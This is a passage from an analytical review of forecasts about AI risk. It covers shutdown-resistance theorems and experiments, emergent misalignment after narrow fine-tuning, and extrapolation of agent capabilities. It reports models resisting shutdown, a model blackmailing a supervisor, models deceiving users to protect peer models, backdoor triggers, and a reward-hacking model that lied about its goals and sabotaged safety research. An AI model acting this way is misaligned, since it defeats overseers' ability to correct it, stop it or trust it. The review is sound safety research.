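Turner and colleagues connect this to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their measure, an agent's power in a state is roughly the reward it could expect from there with a randomly chosen goal. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 1/2, because it has to accept whatever reward its state has. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps a choice of lasting states open. If it can choose between two, it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws, and with three it can expect 3/4.

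### What the theorem assumes

The proof applies to optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They conjecture that the main conclusions still hold in these cases. The result about shutdown also assumes an agent that maximizes average reward over unlimited time. An agent that strongly prefers immediate rewards might accept shutdown if it brought a large reward at the next step.

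The assumption about goals matters more for forecasting. Counting arrangements gives each of them equal weight, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. In the example with four end states, suppose that half of all developers succeed in making shutdown on request the best-rewarded outcome, and the other half produce goals that are effectively random. The share of agents that avoid shutdown then falls from 75% to 37.5%, and the theorem doesn't establish which figure is realistic.

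Nobody in the four-state example asks the agent to stop, either. Thorstad examines a later theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024), in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what the agent expects. Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10, a disaster at −500 and stopping at 0, and believes that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so the agent prefers it to stopping. If an urgent request from its operators raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth −15.5 and the agent should stop. But this works only if the agent counts a disaster for people as a loss.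 An agent that doesn't would treat the request only as a warning that someone is about to press the button.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to account for training mathematically. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour during training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a situation unlike anything in training, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, this second function makes it avoid shutdown. So at most half of the functions favour shutdown in that situation, and the share shrinks as the number of states available for swapping grows.

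Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood with an example about snakes. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even though its training never included that case, because it has learned what theft is. Similarly, a model that has learned to stop when people ask will probably do so in many new situations. His objection fits what researchers know about language models much better than the assumption does. It also means that nobody can estimate the chance of resistance from the structure of the environment alone, since it depends on what a particular model has learned about requests to stop.

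### Palisade Research's experiments

By 2025 companies were selling models that could run commands on a computer and understand a warning about shutdown, so researchers could test the prediction. The AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

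Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen leading models in this way. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The most capable models resisted most, which fits a theory in which a system has to understand its situation before it can resist. The support is weak, however, because their developers also trained them differently from the others.

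Thorstad finds these rates unsurprising because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. Palisade then added an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that the model should comply even if it could not finish its task. When the instruction also stated that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", the rate dropped to 2%.

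Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives quite different figures for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The two sets of figures may differ because Palisade put the instruction in the user's message in some runs and in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions, in others. Its researchers have said that resistance became more common when they moved the instruction to the system prompt.

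### Google DeepMind's explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the behaviour to unclear instructions. The user had asked the model to solve the problems but had not explained what to do if a shutdown got in the way. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, Gemini repeatedly stated that it had to complete its main task, or at least save its progress.

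The team ran each of five conditions 1,000 times.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown announced during the task, no prior warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance. The clarified instructions also told Gemini how to comply, because it had sometimes stopped acting, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The team then gave the same instructions to o3 and o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, even when the message said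 the machine would be wiped and the model replaced.

Google DeepMind concludes that the test is better evidence of accident risk, meaning harm from unclear instructions, than of a model with an agenda of its own. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation that this test is too noisy to detect.

Palisade's researchers listed unclear instructions and survival behaviour among the possible causes, but said these "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. Some models still resisted when Palisade told them that shutdown came before everything else, an instruction that is hard to misread. Gemini sometimes reasoned that such easy maths problems must be a cover for the real puzzle, but Palisade found that harder problems made almost no difference. Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified prompts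 less effective than its own prompts in a test it ran itself. That could mean that Palisade's wording was still unclear, or that resistance persists under all but the best wording.

Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* offers another explanation, that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. Training rewards a model for finishing tasks, so a model that has learned to work around broken software and missing files may treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

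### Whether the experiments confirmed the argument

Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what it had refuted. One objected that the theory of instrumental goals predicts that a model will resist shutdown in order to finish its maths problems. This reader argued that clear instructions stop the resistance because current models give high priority to following instructions, but that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of the idea, in which a model resists because the shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results.

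The condition in which shutdown came after the task helps to separate these positions, because a model with a general drive to survive should still have resisted, while a model that valued staying on only as a means to finish its work had no reason left to resist. None of the three models resisted. This counts against a survival drive in these models, but it is also what we would expect from Omohundro and Bostrom's argument if a model's only goals are to finish the task and follow instructions. The critic was right about this, and the researcher was right that these results give no reason to expect resistance from a model with no unfinished task.

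Thorstad lists several reasons why the experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic cases. Nothing harmful depended on whether the models stopped, Palisade used a single kind of task, and most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. These points are fair, and the last matters most to a forecaster. Bostrom's argument implies that models will tend to resist shutdown, but not how often. Observed rates ran from 0% to 97% depending on the model, the wording and probably the position of one instruction, so a forecaster estimating a new model's rate would have learned more from its prompt than from Bostrom. Supporters who count resistance as evidence for the argument should also accept that the disappearance of that resistance after a few clarifying sentences weakens the case for a strong drive.

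### Tests with other scenarios

In an Anthropic experiment from 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails that revealed a supervisor's plan to shut it down at 5 p.m., and threatened him to prevent it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough to produce this behaviour, and that it continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts. Unclear instructions explain this less well than they explain the maths test. But a warning against harmful acts still doesn't tell a model how to rank its goals, whereas Google DeepMind's successful wording did.

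In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied whether models would protect other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had a good history with, the highest rate in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention the importance of completing a task or goal.

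That detail matters because a different Google DeepMind study had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when researchers removed such language from the prompts. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different behaviours. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz result supports the theory, but awkwardly. The value of staying on gives an agent a reason to protect itself. It gives the agent a reason to protect another model only if that model is likely to be useful to it later, not because the two are friends.

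### Predictions that models may have read

Language models learn from decades of science fiction about machines that resist being shut down, and probably from the work of researchers who predicted such resistance, including Omohundro and Bostrom. A model that reads that it is an AI facing deletion might resist because that is how such stories usually continue. The prediction would then have helped cause the behavior it described, and the resistance would be weak evidence that pursuing goals leads to self-preservation.

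Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose someone thinks models are equally likely to be reasoning about their goals or imitating stories. They expect a capable model to resist in Palisade's test with a probability of 80% if it reasons about its goals and 60% if it imitates stories. Seeing the model resist raises their probability that it reasons about its goals from 50% to only about 57%. If they had expected an imitating model to resist only 5% of the time, the same observation would have raised that probability to about 94%.

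The explanations differ on when models should resist. If models are imitating stories, resistance should be strongest in situations that most resemble those stories, such as when a newer model is about to replace the old one. Reasoning about goals should produce resistance only when shutdown would interfere with a goal. On the maths task, the evidence favours reasoning about goals. Models complied once they had finished their work, and a threat of replacement did not make them resist again when the instructions were clear. Their written reasoning also mentioned the unfinished problems. This evidence is not decisive. An explicit instruction could override an imitated role as easily as a goal, and the test with shutdown after the task did not include the threat of replacement. Models also protect other models, which fits imitation better. A more direct test would compare two models trained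 identically, except that one model's training data contained no writing about AI that resists its makers.

A model may also suspect that the shutdown isn't real. Google DeepMind had a model classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it did not comply immediately. In 33% of these runs, the reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was warned in advance, there were fewer failures, and 89% of them included such reasoning. Evaluation awareness makes the resistance less worrying, because a model that resists while trying to solve a puzzle isn't defending itself. It also makes the perfect compliance less reassuring.

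### Testing the premise of consistent goals

Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner all reason about systems that pursue a goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are still doing so when they fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" fails differently each time, without tending toward any particular outcome. The paper came from an Anthropic fellowship programme and appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

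To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

| Orders placed | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
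|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 104, 116, 104, 116 | 110 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |

The model that always orders 110 boxes behaves as if its target were 110. The one that alternates between 90 and 110 averages the correct target of 100 but misses it on every order. Their total errors are equal, so an ordinary accuracy score could not distinguish them.

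Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

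The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than small ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest group, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

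Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, so averaging ten cuts it to a tenth. This works for exam questions but is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the argument about shutdown has a weak premise, because a system that can't hold on to a goal over a long task is also unlikely to defend itself steadily for the sake of that goal.

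### Whether the measure supports the prediction

Critics have mostly accepted the finding about long reasoning and attacked the conclusion. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would therefore score as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the small networks in the optimiser experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal. In a reply, one of the “Hot Mess” paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

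Palisade's results show why high error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model acted without purpose. Suppose a run scores 1 if the model resists shutdown and 0 if it complies, so that the right answer is 0. If a model resists in a share p of its runs, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and total error is p, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − p. A model that resists in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 10%, which counts as consistent failure. Grok 4, which still resisted in 2% of runs under the strictest instruction, would have an error-incoherence of 98%, yet each of those runs could have been a careful and purposeful attempt to stay on. The measure makes almost any rare misbehaviour look like an accident because it compares separate runs and ignores how well the actions within one run serve a goal.

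*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the experimental results.

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) is concerned with regulators who might rely on the prediction. Jennifer Kinne accepts that frontier models give more scattered answers on complex tasks, but she denies that this is a reason for organisations to worry more about accidents than about wrong goals. The measure compares a model's outputs with one another and with a benchmark's answer key, so it can't establish whether a model stays accurate in open-ended work, where there is no answer key. It would miss what she calls "epistemic drift", in which a model keeps giving consistent answers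 and passing its checks while those answers gradually move away from the truth.

Given correct and current answers to compare against, such drift would show up in the formula as growing bias. Kinne rightly objects that organisations seldom have those answers, and Hägele and colleagues state that their method needs well-defined targets. Kinne's evidence that drift is common is weaker. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. That suggests approval checks miss faults, but a device can be faulty from the start without drifting.

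Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit to the prediction of accidents. They believe that none of their tasks involved a meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a gap exists, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. If Palisade is right that training teaches models to finish tasks at the expense of letting people interrupt them, resistance to shutdown would result from such a gap.

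## Broad misconduct after narrow training, which was not foreseen

Omohundro published his prediction about shutdown 17 years before anyone could test it on a capable system. Researchers observed emergent misalignment, by contrast, before they reasoned about it. A model shows emergent misalignment when a little extra training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

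### The insecure-code experiment

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Evans, who leads the research non-profit Truthful AI, described the 6,000 examples to Filan (2025). In each one, a user who seems to be a novice asks for simple code, for instance to copy a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole.

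After this training the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. The team then asked it questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. When the team asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

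About 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the team's preregistered questions were misaligned. The figure was 20% on eight questions that the team selected because they brought out the behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. A forecast of 20% would have matched the headline result but been about three times too high for the preregistered questions, which were the fairer test.

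The team trained comparison models, which helped isolate the cause. One was trained on almost identical requests to which the assistant always replied with secure code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers. Another was trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, explaining that it was for a computer security class. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this change mostly removed the misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it.

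The team also considered whether it had merely "jailbroken" the insecure-code model, making it willing to help with harmful requests. To check, it trained a separate model to comply with such requests. That model rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

Evans (2025) described a version without code in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April. The team told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and it included numbers such as 666 and 911. A second model, trained on these sequences without the instruction to be evil, became misaligned when the questions resembled the training format. In another version, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who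 didn't know the trigger would have predicted good behaviour.

### What researchers expected

The team found the effect by accident. It had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier study of whether models can describe their own habits, and the models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. Betley wondered whether the rating was true and started asking them about dinner parties. Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy training on one task can make a model answer everything else at random. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly.

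Before publishing, the team asked AI researchers how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real findings with other plausible ones. The researchers did not know that the team already had its result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects early reactions, quotes Evans's summary that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

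The survey's design guards against hindsight, but the results show little about how wrong the respondents were. Evans calls it "a little survey", and his summaries give neither the number of respondents nor their average ratings. Respondents also rated surprise rather than probability, so someone who gave the result a 10% chance and someone who gave it a one in a thousand chance could both have called it highly surprising.

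Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that implied the result. He thinks that the original GPT-4 may already have been capable of the effect and that discovering it would not have been very hard, but nobody seems to have asked before late 2024 whether such narrow training could cause broad misconduct. The survey is the best evidence of what researchers would have predicted if asked, and it suggests that most would have been wrong. Even if they had been right, a company could have used their predictions only if someone had first suspected that training a model on bad code might change its answers to unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner.

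Some readers called the result obvious once it was public. One of them, Colin Fraser, wrote that he had predicted it and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. *On Emergent Misalignment* gives him only modest credit, which seems right, since a model that became rude or started refusing everything would have fitted the prediction equally well. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted the outcome.

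### How well experts predict AI experiments

One surprising result doesn't show that researchers are poor forecasters in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on a larger set of results. They showed the experts pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 pairs from topics they knew, five to a pair.

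The experts' majority vote got 22 of the 45 pairs right (48.9%), while tossing a coin would get half. With so few pairs, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the test can't rule out modest skill. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, raises the result to 60.0%. There was little consensus among the experts. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

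Language models without special training did about as badly. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, even with a tool for finding earlier papers. Wen and colleagues describe such scores as no better than random guessing, which is slightly harsh. They presented each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong if its two answers conflicted, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

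Training on past results made a large difference. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it was right on 77% of the full set and 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs. On 33 pairs in which one idea had never been published, it got 21 right (63.6%), though guessing by coin toss would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat frontier models.

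*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports better predictions in another science. Wen and colleagues consider that task easier, because the model only has to distinguish a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Both tests also provide a question and two possible answers, and before February 2025 nobody had written such a question or its possible answers for insecure code.

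### The explanations offered afterwards

Evans offers an intuition rather than a full explanation, based on the character that a chat model plays. A helpful assistant would almost never slip a security hole into a novice's program, so fine-tuning has to make this behaviour more probable, and making the assistant more malicious in general would do that. Making it malicious only about code would fit the training examples just as well, but such a character hardly ever appears in the text that models learn from, so the general change is easier to learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) express a similar idea in the title of their paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Evans adds that the training pressure fades once the model reliably writes insecure code, which might be why it still gives so many normal answers.

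Fraser suggested instead that fine-tuning had reversed the safety training that OpenAI had already given GPT-4o. If so, the effect should not appear in a base model, which has had no such training. *On Emergent Misalignment* proposed this test in February 2025 and recorded a forecast by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 of an 85% chance that base models would show the effect too. In April Evans reported that base models showed it more strongly than chat models. The team had to phrase its questions in the format of the coding examples, because the base models otherwise replied with code. This format increases misalignment in every model, but the result is still strong evidence against the reversal theory. It is also a problem for *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which attributes the effect to the erosion of existing safety training.

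In February 2025, a commentator known as Janus also predicted that stronger models of the same kind would show stronger effects. GPT-4.1 did show a stronger effect than GPT-4o, with a rate on the eight selected questions that Evans recalled as about 60%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But the original paper had already found weaker effects in weaker models, so anyone could have made the same prediction by extending that pattern, without a theory.

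To look for the malicious character inside the model, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies one feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also responds to jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a new personality. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature pushed the original model towards misalignment more than strengthening any other feature did.

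Later work showed that a single bad character doesn't fully explain this behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some other features become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening several of these restored good behaviour, but weakening them in the original model often had little effect.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak characters. By adjusting single features, the researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. This is good evidence that such features cause the behaviour and that OpenAI's finding was not limited to its own models. It is less useful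 for forecasting, because the researchers identified the features by comparing models before and after the harmful training.

Anthropic's November 2025 study came closer to a prediction. Its researchers wanted to know whether the effect would appear in something like the company's normal training. As Evans recounted to 80,000 Hours, they trained a Claude model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned this form of reward hacking, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to maximize reward, then told the user it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

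Evans's account implies the direction of this result, since a character who cheats may well do other bad things. The researchers were also extending a known finding, so they knew what to look for. But the account gives no way to calculate how often the model would lie or commit sabotage. It also did not prevent another surprise at Anthropic. The company trains "helpful-only" models to answer every request so that it can measure their dangerous abilities, and some of these unintentionally turned out somewhat misaligned. Evans thinks learning to help with bad activities probably gave them a worse disposition, but this explanation also came after the event.

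*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area of research, raises a different challenge. It classed as misaligned 5.88% of the coherent answers from models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% from models fine-tuned on harmless scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. If harmless preferences can have the same effect, the training data need not portray a malicious character. These rates are low, however, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that any single rate depends on the grader, the cut-off and the questions. A rate can also reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

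### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can now foresee such effects. They fine-tuned 17 models using 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The task was to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase one kind of misbehaviour by more than harmless data would. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases.

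Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
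| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four calculated signals | 0.785 |
| A statistical formula using the same four signals | 0.801 |

Two of the signals are how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. For the other two, an AI system reads the dataset and rates how consistently the examples push towards this misbehaviour, and how strongly they push towards whichever misbehaviour they encourage most. This last signal comes from the persona account, in which data that create a bad character should cause many kinds of misbehaviour at once. The formula relies heavily on it, so an idea from the persona account has helped to predict results for new models and new data. That doesn't prove the account, because data that push harder towards bad behaviour might cause more of it for other reasons.

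The improvement looks smaller against a naive baseline. Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate and answered 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The formula scored 0.134, about a fifth lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant answer, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

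Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what models do in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. All the datasets had 1,000 examples, and the models learned by imitating them, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning like that in Anthropic's study. Someone also has to name the misbehaviour before the forecaster can predict it. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some kinds of misbehaviour from the forecaster's training and checking whether it can still flag them, which would be closer to the position researchers were in before February 2025.

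## Agent abilities forecast from historical trends

Forecasting abilities is easier than predicting emergent misalignment, which surprised researchers partly because nobody had thought to ask about it. A benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring in advance, and forecasters can extrapolate from earlier models' scores.

Such a series can predict what a system could do if someone gave it the task and suitable tools, but not what it will do. If a trend implies that next year's agents will be able to break into a small company's network, the company knows that a criminal with such an agent would be dangerous. The trend doesn't show how often the same agent, told to book hotel rooms, would break into a hotel's system to get a better rate, because that depends on the agent's training, instructions and safeguards. Ability does limit behaviour, since an agent that can't break into a network won't do so.

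Even that limit is hard to measure, because scores depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a few simple tools, solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

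### Predictions for January 2026

Some earlier forecasts relied on human judgement. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but the best model solved 50.3%. Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to past results instead. The team came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

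Their method first predicts a model's general ability from its release date, using a straight line through the best models of the past. The measure of ability is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, beating a strong opponent raises the rating more than beating a weak one. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

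score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b)).

The team chose a and b to fit models with known ratings and scores. The curve keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. It flattens near the top, so the same gain in rating adds more to a score of 50% than to one of 90%.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods by backtesting, which means predicting results that are already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, used the first group to predict the second, the first two to predict the third, and so on. For the best models of each period, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release date. A method that replaced the Elo rating with a summary of several benchmark scores had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted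 only two months, so the backtest was weak evidence about a forecast made eleven months ahead.

The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the team's own simple agent, which could send at most 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results that others had reported.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Predicted date of strong performance (95% interval) |
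|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, security challenges | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench, where the team had no high-elicitation results to use.

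### How the predictions turned out

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, about six points below the high forecast. A forecast of no improvement from the earlier 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low, so the trend was clearly more accurate than this naive baseline. The low forecast was for the team's own simple agent, so scores that companies obtain with their own tools can't be used to test it.

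The benchmark itself may explain some of the six-point gap. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 or so problems, about 16% of the benchmark, and solved the rest would score about 84%. To reach 87%, a model would have to pass some of the faulty tests, perhaps by remembering the published fix. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

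The forecast for Cybench was probably too low. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges, about ten points above the high forecast, although the model was given ten attempts per challenge. Nobody seems to have published a comparable RE-Bench average for January 2026. The forecast interval for reaching expert level on that benchmark covers nearly eight years, so it would have been hard to prove wrong in any case.

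Some of the team thought the estimates were too conservative, according to Apollo Research's summary of the work (2025), which has the same title as the paper. Almost all the models behind the forecast had improved through larger pretraining, and OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer. The Cybench result is consistent with their view, but the high forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was slightly too optimistic.

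### Why smooth training produces uneven scores

Developers would like to predict a model's test scores before training it, from the computing power they plan to use. They can already predict its average error at guessing the next word, which falls smoothly as computing power grows, but scores on particular tests are much less regular. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) offers an explanation for this irregularity in multiple-choice tests.

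Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model's top choice is right. If it puts more than 0.4 on one wrong answer, its top choice is wrong. A hypothetical series of three models shows how this affects a trend.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | correct |
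| Medium | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | incorrect |
| Large | 0.45 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | correct |

The probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the result goes from correct to incorrect and back. To predict the result, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

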